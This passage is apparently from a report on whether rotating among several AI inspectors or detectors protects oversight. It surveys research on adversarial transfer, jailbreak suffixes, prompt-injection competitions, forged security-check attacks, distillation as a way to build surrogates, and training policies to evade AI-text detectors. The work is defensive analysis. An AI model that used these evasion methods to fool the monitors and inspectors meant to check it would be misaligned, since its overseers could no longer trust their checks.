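*Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) tested rotation as a game of up to 20 rounds. In each round, the defender draws a CIFAR-10 network at random, and the evader receives that network's gradient and takes one small step along it. The evader wins as soon as the drawn network misclassifies the image. The evader doesn't have to choose which network to attack, because its changes to the image accumulate over the rounds against whichever networks are drawn.

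| Pool | Average rounds until the evader won |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| Three ordinary networks of different designs | 4.6 |
| One ordinary and one hardened network of the same design | 5.5 to 5.8 |
| One hardened network | 8.1 to 8.5 |
| Three hardened networks of different designs | 9.7 |

Rotating among three hardened designs delayed the evader by little more than one round compared with using one of them all the time, and each average has a margin of error of almost a round. Adding an ordinary network to a hardened one made the defence worse, because the evader has to succeed only once and the ordinary network was usually the first to fail. Mixing hardened and ordinary networks lowered transfer in Morphence, but when one success is enough for the evader, that benefit is smaller than the harm from including a weaker network.

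The averages in Ares cover only the games that the evader won, so they show how long rotation delays a successful evader but not how often it prevents evasion.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the evader's success to gradients that point the same way in every network. They report cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.97 between ResNet-18 and VGG11, two networks with different designs. This is weak evidence, because each experiment used a single image. The paper also describes what it measured in two ways, as the similarity of the gradients and as the similarity of the accumulated changes to the image. Accumulated changes would look alike partly because every round builds on the previous ones. Liu and colleagues found that the same attacks worked on networks whose gradients were almost perpendicular, so rotation can fail even when gradients aren't aligned.

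Martin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Effective Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial AI*, reached a similar conclusion in work for military systems, with facial recognition as one possible use. They combined a pool of models trained to be diverse with random changes to the input and output. An evader with full access completely bypassed the random outputs by attacking a stand-in that had no randomness. They concluded that, despite this training, the models "lacked the diversity necessary" for a moving target defence. Against an evader without full access, they found that the defence depends crucially on attacks not transferring between models.

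### How a poor test made rotation look strong

A few years earlier, rotation had seemed to work even against evaders with full access. The 2020 paper *Randomization matters* proposed the two-network defence discussed in the theory section, in which a hardened network gives about 90% of the answers. In the usual test, this defence improved robust accuracy by about 15 percentage points over the hardened network alone. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the improvement was an artefact of the test.

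The usual test follows the gradient of the average loss, weighting each network by its chance of being drawn, but it can miss attacks that are easy to find. Suppose two simple inspectors are equally likely to be drawn and have perpendicular gradients, and an image lies 0.9 units from each one's decision boundary. An evader who may move the image by 1 unit can head straight for either boundary, cross it, and succeed half the time. Following the average gradient moves the image only 0.71 units towards each boundary, which fools neither inspector, so the tester would wrongly report that the pool is safe.

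Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC to avoid this. It takes the networks one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be drawn. For each, it estimates the shortest route to a wrong answer, adds a step in that direction large enough to cross the decision boundary, and scales the total change back to the permitted size. It keeps the new change only if this does not raise the rotation's expected accuracy. For simple linear classifiers, they proved that ARC always finds a successful change if one exists and every classifier starts out correct, a guarantee the averaged attack lacks.

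On CIFAR-10, a rotation of two ResNet-20 networks had a robust accuracy of 61.1% under the averaged attack and 40.7% under ARC. The hardened network alone scored 42.4% under ARC, so the defender would have done better without the second network. Dbouk and Shanbhag repeated the comparison on four image datasets, with two ways of limiting the size of the change. Under ARC, the rotation did worse than the hardened network alone in seven of the eight cases.

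Making the averaged attack more thorough, with ten random restarts, did not expose the problem. The attack did slightly worse, leaving the rotation at 63.0%. Attacking the hardened network alone worked better than averaging when that network answered at least 80% of the time. Anyone who tests a rotating pool of inspectors could make the same mistake, since an attack may fail only because it handles the random choice of model badly.

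### Rotation among hardened models

In the 2023 paper that contains the theory of rotation described earlier, Dbouk and Shanbhag used a version of ARC to measure what rotation achieves when every network in the pool is hardened. They also proposed a method called BARRE for training such pools. It starts with one hardened network. Each further network begins as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole rotation so far, including itself. Each network is meant to resist attacks that work on the others without becoming an easy target.

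The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three network designs when the evader can change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 levels. Each pool contains five networks, or four for ResNet-18. MRBoost is a method for training panels, but here the defender picks one member at random instead of combining them.

| Defender | ResNet-20 | MobileNetV1 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hardened network | 42.0% | 46.2% | 48.7% |
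| Hardened networks that differ only in their random start | 45.8% | 49.6% | 51.4% |
| Members of an MRBoost panel | 46.7% | 48.9% | 51.8% |
| Networks trained with BARRE | 47.4% | 49.9% | 52.1% |

These gains held up against an attack designed for rotation, but they are small. The single ResNet-20 has a risk of 58%. Choosing at random, with equal probability, among five equally good networks would reduce the risk to 58/5, or about 12%, if no change to an input fooled more than one of them. BARRE reduced it to 53%, about a ninth of that possible improvement. With each network chosen about equally often, a risk of 53% means that the attack fooled an average of 2.6 of the five networks at once, compared with 2.9 for five identical copies.

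Most of the improvement on ResNet-20 came from different random starts alone, which added 3.8 percentage points. Training the networks to complement each other added another 1.6 points. BARRE reached 44.4% with two networks, and each additional network raised this by about one point.

A better inspector can improve protection more than a larger pool. One hardened ResNet-18 scored 48.7%, higher than any of the ResNet-20 rotations, though it uses about 14 times as much computation per image. Rotation adds no computation per image because only one network runs on each. A BARRE rotation of four ResNet-20 networks scored 46.4%, and an MRBoost panel that ran all four of its networks on every image scored 46.3%. Where examining a case takes a lot of computation, as it would for a large body of code, rotation could give the defender about the same protection as a panel with a quarter of the computation.

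Models that work well as an ensemble don't always work well when a defender picks one at random. For MobileNetV1, the best selection probabilities included a zero for the fifth MRBoost network. It had been trained to improve the ensemble's combined prediction, which did not make it reliable by itself.

### Training models to differ

BARRE hardens its networks and treats their differences as a secondary aim. Other researchers have made difference the main goal, with four well-known methods:

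- ADP (2019) trains networks to spread their remaining probability differently over the wrong answers.
- GAL (2019) pushes the networks' gradients apart.
- DVERGE (2020) trains networks to rely on different non-robust features, the faint patterns described earlier.
- TRS (2021) combines dissimilar gradients with smoothness, following the theory described earlier.

These methods were designed for panels, mainly to stop attacks from transferring. ADP failed first, when *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) got past it and twelve other published defences by fitting the attack to each one. The TRS experiments in the theory section showed that dissimilar gradients, which are GAL's goal, are not enough by themselves to stop transfer.

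DVERGE seems to stop most attacks from transferring between networks, but it leaves a rotating pool vulnerable to attacks built on all its networks together. In their 2022 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three published DVERGE networks. Each classified about 87% of images correctly when the attack was built on one of the others, but none withstood attacks built on itself. If the evader could attack only one network at a time, a defender who picked each network with equal probability would therefore get about 58% accuracy. The averaged attack on the whole pool reduced this to 43.4%, and ARC reduced it to 14.9%.

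The last figure corresponds to a risk of 85.1%. When each network is equally likely to be drawn, multiplying this risk by three gives the average number of networks fooled by one change, 2.55. So although an attack on one network rarely worked on the other two, the evader could usually find a change that fooled two or all three of them. A defender who had measured only the transfer rate would have badly underestimated the risk.

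Rotations of ADP and TRS networks were also vulnerable to ARC. For TRS, as for DVERGE, the averaged attack made the pool look much stronger than it was. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that pushing gradients apart can cause this overestimate, because it makes the step between two networks less useful without removing other successful changes. Ahmed and colleagues had suggested gradient diversity to fix the failures they saw in Ares, and planned to test TRS next. The ARC results cast doubt on that remedy unless the networks are also hardened.

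None of the methods that Dbouk and Shanbhag tested protected a rotation against an evader with access to every model. These methods still help against transferred attacks at level 3 if the evader can't build good surrogates for the whole pool. Against stronger evaders, adversarially training each model individually has a much better record.

### Defences of different kinds

All the pools so far contain models that work in much the same way, but *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) compares defences that work on different principles. One defence, BaRT, distorts each image at random before classifying it. Another, Trash is Treasure, has one network attack the image and a second classify the result. The paper also covers hardened networks and spiking networks, which pass signals as pulses.

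They built attacks on each defence with the best method they had for it, then tried those attacks on the other defences. On CIFAR-10, the transfer rate averaged only 21.6%. In one pairing, only 0.8% of the attacks on a BaRT network that applies one random distortion also fooled a hardened vision transformer. No attack on a single defence was effective against all the others.

The 0.8% comes partly from the weakness of the BaRT network, not only from the difference in kind. That network was very weak, with a robust accuracy of 3.4%, so a weak attack is enough to defeat it. A hardened network would resist many such attacks even if the two were otherwise similar. The transformer was not especially strong either, and classified 25% of images correctly when attacked directly.

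Suppose a defender chooses between these two models by coin toss. An evader who attacks only the BaRT network succeeds on nearly 97% of images when that network is chosen and almost never when the transformer is, which averages to about 49%. Attacking only the transformer gives about 38%, or slightly more. But a single change may defeat both models on many images. If such a change exists for every image on which the transformer can be fooled, the evader's success rate rises to about 86%. The transfer rate of 0.8% is compatible with any success rate between 49% and 86%, because it describes changes that were not designed to fool the transformer.

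An attack built against both kinds of defence is therefore a harder test, but it is also harder to build. The evader has to average over BaRT's random distortions, some of which have no usable gradient, and balance the result against a network with a very different structure. Rathbun and colleagues developed MAGE for this purpose, an attack that adds up the gradients of all the defences with adjustable weights and steps in the combined direction. Because MAGE also follows a blend of gradients, it could share the weakness that ARC exposed in the averaged attack, especially where only some of the defences can be fooled together.

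Rathbun and colleagues then calculated how a defender should choose among these defences, sometimes combining their votes or rejecting images on which they disagree. They report 37.3% more robustness on CIFAR-10 than any single defence they tested, and 45.65% more on Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection. As in MTDeep, both sides in their game choose from a fixed list of options. This is a fairer test than MTDeep's because the evader's list includes attacks on several defences at once. However, an evader free to search for any permitted change to an image could do better.

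## Experiments: transfer between language models

An inspector that reads code and documents would probably be a language model, so the evader would attack it with text. Such a model follows instructions, including ones planted in the material it reads. Most studies of transfer measure jailbreaks that get a model to answer a harmful request. A laboratory would instead want a verdict of "pass", but both attacks use the input to override the model's training.

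The first large studies seemed to contradict each other. In 2023, text attacks built on open models, whose parameters anyone can download, also worked on closed ones. A year later, images built to defeat eight models at once worked on all eight but on almost no other models.

### Text attacks on open and closed models

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) looked for short strings of mostly meaningless text that would make a model comply with many harmful requests. They built the strings using two or four open models, then tested them on closed models with 388 requests. The table shows how often each closed model complied.

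| Closed model | Request alone | With one string | With any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column is closer to the situation at a gate, and the column for one string is closer to an audit. Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because some of their surrogates, the Vicuna models, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers and were in effect partial copies of it. They also found that transfer rose at first and then fell as the search went on, because the strings became too closely fitted to the surrogates.

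*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) repeated the attack on 13 open models and found that it transferred inconsistently. The attack again succeeded on GPT-3.5 but had little success on GPT-4. The strings worked on some models that had learned to refuse by imitating example answers. On average, they had no effect on three models that had undergone preference training, which rewards the answers that people or a scoring model prefer. They did not transfer reliably even between two sizes of Llama 2. But the method often failed on these models even when it had full access to them, so the attack may have been too weak to show whether the models share weaknesses.

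How well an attack transfers between models seems to depend on the attack method. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares several methods, all using the same small open model as the surrogate. A 2023 method succeeded on 2.0% of requests to the closed model o4-mini and 2.7% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the best newer method succeeded on 64.0% and 71.3%.

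Success rates vary a good deal between closed models. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks from one open model succeeded on nine closed models at average rates ranging from 17.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 47.5% (Gemini 3 Pro). The experiments do not separate the effect of the models' training from that of any filters the companies run around them.

Transfer rates also depend on what counts as success. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 attacks that had received the highest harm score, 5, on an open model from OpenAI and replayed them unchanged on GPT-5. There, 28 scored at least 4, but only seven scored 5, so the transfer rate could be reported as 70% or 17.5%. An inspector's verdict is easier to score because the inspector either flags the case or does not.

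### Images that defeated eight models but no ninth

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input. Typically, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a small network converts these into the form a language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked and tested more than 40 such models. They adjusted an image until the models they attacked with it answered harmful requests.

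For each of three groups of eight models, researchers made one image that defeated all eight. This took about as many steps as defeating a single model. But each image failed on every model outside its group, even though using more models to make an attack had helped it transfer between image classifiers. The images failed even when the new model shared a vision encoder or language model with one in the group.

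Schaeffer and colleagues found that attacks transferred only between near-copies of a model. They trained one model on a set of data, and trained others from the same starting point on that set plus more. An image made to attack the first model raised the others' harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the first model. Two more passes through the same training data also weakened the attack, leaving a score of about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. An image made to attack eight close relatives of a target together usually worked almost as well on the target as on those eight. The exception was a target trained in two stages instead of one.

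Rotating among the models in one of those groups of eight would not have helped a defender against a level 2 evader, because a single image fooled all eight. A separately built ninth model would have stopped the same attack.

### Changes to the input and changes inside the model

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain the contradiction by distinguishing attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its representation, an intermediate list of values that the network computes from the input. They start with two networks that give the same answer to every input but represent the inputs differently.

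The first network turns an input x into a representation φ(x) with H values. Its answer is

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where w, the readout direction, sets how much each value counts. The second network has the same representation transformed by an invertible matrix Q, and a readout that compensates for this:

φ′(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w′ = Qᵀw.

The matrices cancel, so the second network's answer is (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x), the same as the first's.

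Suppose the evader changes the input by δ. The second network's answer becomes

w′ · φ′(x + δ) = w · φ(x + δ),

which is again the first network's answer. The attack transfers perfectly, however different the two networks are inside.

Now suppose the evader adds δ to the representation instead. The first network's answer changes by w · δ. The second network's answer is

w′ · (φ′(x) + δ) = w · φ(x) + w · Qδ,

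so it changes by w · Qδ. For the two effects to agree whatever δ is, Qᵀw must equal w, which means that the transformation has to preserve the readout direction.

In two dimensions, let w be (1, 0) and let Q rotate every vector by 90 degrees. Adding (1, 0) to the representation raises the first network's answer by 1. Q rotates that change to (0, 1), which is perpendicular to w, so the second network's answer stays the same.

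If Q is a random rotation and the evader uses the strongest attack of a given size, the average effect on the second network is zero. The standard deviation is 1/√H of the effect on the first network. For H = 4,096, a common number of values in language models, that is 1.6%. Half the time, the attack moves the second network's answer in the opposite direction from what the evader wants.

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues ran four sets of experiments. First, they trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random starts. Attacks on the pixels fooled the other classifiers about as often as the classifiers used to build the attacks, or slightly less often. Attacks on an inner layer transferred much less, although those on the first layer sometimes worked. Making larger changes or using more surrogates did not help.

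Gupta and colleagues next attacked language models with soft prompts, lists of values that enter the model in place of words. These could make the attacked model answer harmful requests, but they had almost no effect on other models whose representations had the same number of values. The soft prompts were unreliable even on the models they were built for, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the result can show.

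In the third set of experiments, they used text alone to attack 16 vision-language models from the family in which image attacks had failed to transfer. They built each attack string on two models and tried it on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. There was some sign that sharing a language model helped, but sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference.

In the last set of experiments, the researchers tested whether attacks on representations transfer when the representations line up. They retrained one Llama model on three different datasets and saved 13 versions. The average cosine similarity between the representations of any two versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Soft prompts now transferred consistently. Attacks on vision-language models also transferred when the researchers changed the connecting network's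 output, using only the language model behind it to guide the changes.

The derivation does not by itself explain why the image attacks failed. An image is an input to the whole vision-language model, so if two models computed the same function, any image that fooled one would fool the other. Gupta and colleagues therefore also claim that an image acts on the language model much like a change to its representation, because each connecting network translates images in its own way. No two of the models they compared represented images similarly just after the connecting network, which supports this claim. But on this explanation, the failure depends on these particular models and attacks, so a better attack might transfer.

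### A transferable image

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, made such an attack with a single surrogate. They required the image to keep working when moved, turned or resized, and aimed for the meaning of the desired answer rather than its exact words. On three collections of harmful requests, the attack succeeded against five other open models 71%, 52% and 59% of the time on average. Without any attack, those models complied with 41%, 6% and 35% of the requests. Part of the gain came from wording that accompanied the image. The image itself added a little over 30 percentage points on two of the collections.

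The gains on closed models were smaller. Compliance rose from 26% to 39% for GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% for Claude 3 Haiku. All three are small models. As Cui and colleagues added constraints, letter-like shapes appeared in the image. They argue that such shapes transfer because developers commonly train vision-language models to read text in pictures.

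Attacks that change what a model sees had already transferred well. For example, altered photographs got GPT-4o to describe a cat that was not there. These attacks do not require the model to disobey anything. An inspector that examines satellite photographs would have to withstand attacks of this kind.

### The consequence for a pool

A laboratory cannot edit an inspector's internal representations. The laboratory's code, documents and images all reach the inspector as input, as does the behaviour of an AI model that has learned to satisfy a judge (covered in the next section). The work of Gupta and colleagues therefore gives no reason to expect different internals alone to protect a pool of inspectors. In their derivation, two inspectors can have completely different internals and still pass exactly the same disguised violations.

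Inspectors with different designs or training may still reach different verdicts on disguised cases, but a defender can confirm this only by testing them on such cases. The failed image attacks offer some hope for inspectors that receive evidence through separately trained components, but the results of Cui and colleagues suggest this protection may not last.

### Similar models and strong attacks

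In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for measurable signs that a text attack will transfer. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts from each of 20 open models. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. They called an attack's average score on a model its strength, and counted an attack as successful if its best score was at least 0.5.

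To measure similarity, they gave two models the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly. The similarity of the two models is

(neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in either).

If the models agree on 60 of every prompt's 100 neighbours, the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Rotations don't affect this measure, so two networks related by a rotation Q, as in the derivation, would score 1 even if their cosine similarity were near zero. It is therefore better than cosine similarity for predicting whether attacks on the input transfer.

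An attack's strength on one model was always a good guide to whether it would succeed on another when the two models were very similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar. This relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. A defender with access to the models' internals could use the similarity measure to reject inspectors that are too alike, but a low score would not show that attacks fail to transfer.

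In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues also found that the strength of an attack matters. They used the 2023 method to generate 10,000 strings for each of four open models. For each model, they calculated a refusal direction, which is the average representation of harmful requests minus that of harmless ones. Moving a representation along this direction makes a model more likely to refuse.

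Most of Ball and colleagues' tests concern whether a string built for one request also works on other requests to the same model. In three of the four models, the best predictor of this was how far the string pushed the representation away from refusal. Similarity in meaning between the two requests mattered little. They then made their search favour strings that pushed further, which raised the success rate on one model from 1.4% to 2.1%.

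The experiments on transfer between models covered only Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, both small. Strings built on Llama, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama. A larger push again predicted success when strings were transferred from Llama to Qwen. From Qwen to Llama, too few strings worked for the analysis to find anything.

### Strong and weak inspectors in one pool

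Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same asymmetry on a much larger scale in a public competition they organized, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The setting was close to inspection, since participants hid instructions in emails, web pages or code that an AI agent would read while doing someone else's task, and some of the agents were reviewing changes to software. An attack usually succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and left no sign of it in its final report. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

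Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the others at rates of 44% to 81%. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked in 25% to 64% of tries against other weak models, but in 0% against Opus 4.5. Attacks also often failed when repeated on the same model. At least half of those that had succeeded against the more robust models worked on them again, so some of the attacks on Opus may have worked about as well on other models as on Opus.

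This pattern is bad for rotation because, if a defender draws either Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, an evader who has an attack for Opus will often beat both. By Dbouk and Shanbhag's rule for two inspectors, the defender would probably do better to use the strongest model every time. Attacks on Opus are harder to find, though, since only 0.5% of attempts on it succeeded, compared with 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could adapt an attack from one model to another during the competition, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

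Some attacks spread very widely. One template, with only small changes of wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) found much less transfer in a test on newer models. Uchibeke took attacks that people had written for prize money, which aimed to make a banking agent pay the wrong recipient, and replayed them on 14 models from eight companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Uchibeke's company makes the safeguard that the benchmark was designed to test, but the counts here come from runs without it.

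In the settings where the agent could pay only approved recipients, Uchibeke replayed 2,809 attacks. With the attacker's full sequence of messages, 73 attacks beat at least one of the 14 models. Of these, 33 beat exactly one, 28 beat two, and none beat more than five. They beat 1.8 models on average, so one of these attacks would have beaten a randomly chosen model about 13% of the time. Five models never paid a forbidden recipient, so using any one of them every time would have done better than rotation.

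These figures probably understate what a determined evader could do. Nobody had tuned the attacks to the 14 models, and Uchibeke ran each attack only once per model in each format, so some failures may be due to chance. Counting attacks individually also hides how many models a technique can beat. Most of the successes came from a group of 103 attempts, each containing a forged record of a security check. No single attempt beat more than five models, but together the attempts beat seven. A laboratory that knows a technique works can reword it for each inspector.

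### Inspectors that learned from each other

Inspectors from rival companies or countries may not give defenders a varied pool if one developer has distilled another's model, that is, trained its own model on the other's answers. Zou and colleagues had suspected that distillation helps attacks transfer, and Angell and colleagues tested this on three pairs of open models from different families.

In each pair, one model, the student, was trained on the answers that the other, the teacher, gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its safety training. This process, called distillation, involved no harmful requests to the teacher. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by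 0.10 to 0.12. In all three, attacks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, including new attacks built on the student after distillation.

An evader could use the same method to build a surrogate. It would send the inspector only ordinary questions, which attract less attention than hundreds of strange variants. It would need many questions, but fewer than 52,000 might be enough, because similarity rose mostly early in training.

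The United States and China also disagree about distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters (2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing models.

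If the accusation is right, an American and a Chinese inspector might share more weaknesses than their origins suggest. The evidence on current models is limited and mixed. The forged security check in Uchibeke's test worked on all five Chinese models and on two of OpenAI's three, but on none from Anthropic, Google or Meta. Results from one technique cannot show that distillation was the cause. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL almost never worked on the two strongest Claude models, but this may only be because those models were much more robust. Angell and colleagues' largest student had 14 billion parameters, and they trained it on a single pass through the teacher's answers, so their results do not establish how much distillation raises transfer between the largest models.

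## Experiments: behaviour trained against one evaluator and tested on others

Most attacks so far disguise one piece of evidence at a time. A laboratory could go further and train a model to write its code and reports, rewarding the model whenever a copy of the inspector approves. The model would learn a general way of working that passes inspection, and could use it on projects the inspector has never seen. Experiments that train models this way produce the behaviour closest to what a real inspector would examine.

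### How the experiments work

Researchers call the model in training the policy. For each task x it produces an answer y, an evaluator gives that answer a score r(x, y), and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most of the studies below maximize

average of [r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and KL measures how far the behaviour of the two has drifted apart. The constant β sets the penalty for drifting. When Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, made this penalty very weak, their policy fooled its evaluator almost completely but wrote nonsense.

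After training, the researchers freeze the policy and show its output to held-out evaluators. If the evaluators detect AI-written text, the correct verdict is always the same, so evasion has transferred if a held-out detector passes more of the text than it would have without the training. If the evaluators instead judge whether answers are correct, a held-out judge may give higher scores because the policy has improved. Evasion has transferred only if the judge's approval rises and the answers' real quality does not, so researchers need a separate way to check the answers.

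### Text detectors

David and Gervais (2025), in *AuthorMist*, trained six copies of a small language model to rewrite AI-written text. Each copy's only reward came from a different detector. Four of the detectors were commercial services, and the ones labelled OpenAI and Hello SimpleAI were free to download. Each copy then rewrote 300 AI-written texts, and all six detectors scored the rewrites. The table gives the percentage that passed as human.

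| Detector examining the text | Unaltered AI text | Trained against GPTZero | Trained against OpenAI | Trained against Hello SimpleAI | Trained against Sapling | Trained against Originality | Trained against Winston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 4 | 92 | 2 | 10 | 41 | 84 | 86 |
| OpenAI | 100 | 19 | 96 | 42 | 85 | 93 | 52 |
| Hello SimpleAI | 50 | 82 | 82 | 98 | 95 | 100 | 98 |
| Sapling | 2 | 99 | 2 | 23 | 98 | 100 | 97 |
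| Originality | 0 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 94 | 68 |
| Winston | 33 | 100 | 12 | 73 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The policy trained against Originality passed every other detector at least 84% of the time, while the one trained against OpenAI's detector almost never passed GPTZero, Sapling or Originality. OpenAI's detector already passed all of the unaltered text, so that policy probably had little to learn from it. Transfer also differed by direction. The policy trained against GPTZero passed Sapling 99% of the time, but the one trained against Sapling passed GPTZero only 41% of the time. In a few cases, training against one detector made the text more likely to be flagged by another. For example, OpenAI's detector passed only 19% of the text from the policy trained against GPTZero.

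Rotating detectors would have helped the defender little here. GPTZero is the defender's best single choice, and a policy trained against it passes 92% of the time. If the defender instead chose among all six detectors at random with equal probability, the policy trained against Originality would pass 95% of the time. Other probabilities could not reduce that policy's pass rate below 84%, which is its rate against GPTZero and its lowest against any of the six.

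These figures overstate how much evasion transferred. David and Gervais also trained a copy by imitation, with no detector as a reward, and its rewritten text passed GPTZero 82% of the time. The policy trained against Originality passed 84% of the time, so almost all of its success on GPTZero came from rewriting alone. Training against Originality made a larger difference on Sapling, where the pass rate was 58% for the imitation copy and 100% for the policy. The system also writes eight versions of each passage and keeps the one with the lowest average detector score, and the held-out detectors may have been included in that average.

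How much AI-written text a detector passes also depends on its threshold. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a detector rates a random AI-written text as more machine-like than a random human one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. GPTZero passed 84% of the text from the policy trained against Originality as human, but its AUROC on that text was still 0.84. A stricter threshold would have caught more of it but also flagged more human-written text.

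Nicks and colleagues had earlier trained a language model to write less detectable text, instead of rewriting it afterwards. The next table shows AUROC for four free detectors. The two RoBERTa detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI text. DetectGPT and DetectLLM rephrase a passage slightly and measure how much less predictable it becomes to a language model.

| Detector examining the text | Before training | Trained against RoBERTa-large | Trained against DetectGPT |
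|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| DetectLLM | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

Evasion transferred within each kind of detector but not between kinds, which is what a defender would want from a pool of detectors. This pattern did not always hold. A policy trained against a simpler detector, which looks at how highly a language model ranks each word, lowered RoBERTa-base's AUROC to 0.47. That is worse than guessing and lower than the 0.61 the policy reached against the detector it was trained against.

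A free detector can also serve as a surrogate for a commercial one. Training against RoBERTa-large reduced Originality's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.69, compared with 0.62 after training against Originality itself. Nicks and colleagues note that Originality uses a model similar to RoBERTa-large. An evader without a good surrogate could query the commercial detector directly. Fewer than 10,000 queries were enough for useful training, and they typically cost less than $150.

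Policies trained against the detectors that were hardest to beat were generally the best at evading other detectors. Training against Winston lowered its AUROC to 0.20, but the median across the five detectors in the commercial test was still 0.78. Training against Originality lowered its AUROC only to 0.62, and the median was also 0.62. Nicks and colleagues suggest that strong detectors rely on features that any accurate detector would use. Originality was also the most useful training target in the AuthorMist experiment, and in the prompt injection competition, attacks on the strongest AI agents transferred best. But DetectGPT did not fit the trend, and the medians include the detector that each policy trained against. If the pattern holds, adding one excellent inspector to a weak pool also gives the evader a better model to train against.

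Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a rewriting policy against a detector called MAGE and required the rewritten text to stay close to the original in meaning. They then tested the policy on four other detectors, alongside AuthorMist and plain rewriting, which is the baseline needed to interpret transfer figures. The table again gives the percentage of texts that passed as human.

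| Detector examining the text | Unaltered AI text | Plain rewriting | AuthorMist | Trained against MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 1 | 3 | 6 | 73 |
| OpenAI RoBERTa | 32 | 47 | 57 | 58 |
| RADAR | 28 | 26 | 35 | 36 |
| Binoculars | 47 | 74 | 95 | 92 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 53 | 74 | 96 | 91 |

Training against MAGE improved on plain rewriting by 70 percentage points on MAGE itself, but by only 10 to 18 points on the other four detectors. AuthorMist did about as well on those four without training against MAGE, though it kept less of the original meaning. Some of what a policy learns therefore seems to work on many detectors, whichever one it trained against, but most of the gain on MAGE did not transfer.

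Wang and colleagues also trained a policy against RADAR, using a different collection of text. On that collection, it passed RADAR 95% of the time and MAGE 19%. The policy trained against MAGE passed MAGE 86% of the time and RADAR 65%. A defender who always used MAGE would therefore face an evasion rate of up to 86% from these two policies. Choosing MAGE at random about 31% of the time and RADAR otherwise would lower that to about 71%, whichever policy the evader used. This reduction assumes that the evader never trains one policy against both detectors, and none of the three studies tested such training.

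A specialized detector may also help. When Wang and colleagues tested their policy on AI-written peer reviews, a detector trained on reviews from the same conference kept more of its ability to separate human from AI text than the general detectors did.

### Policies trained against several judges at once

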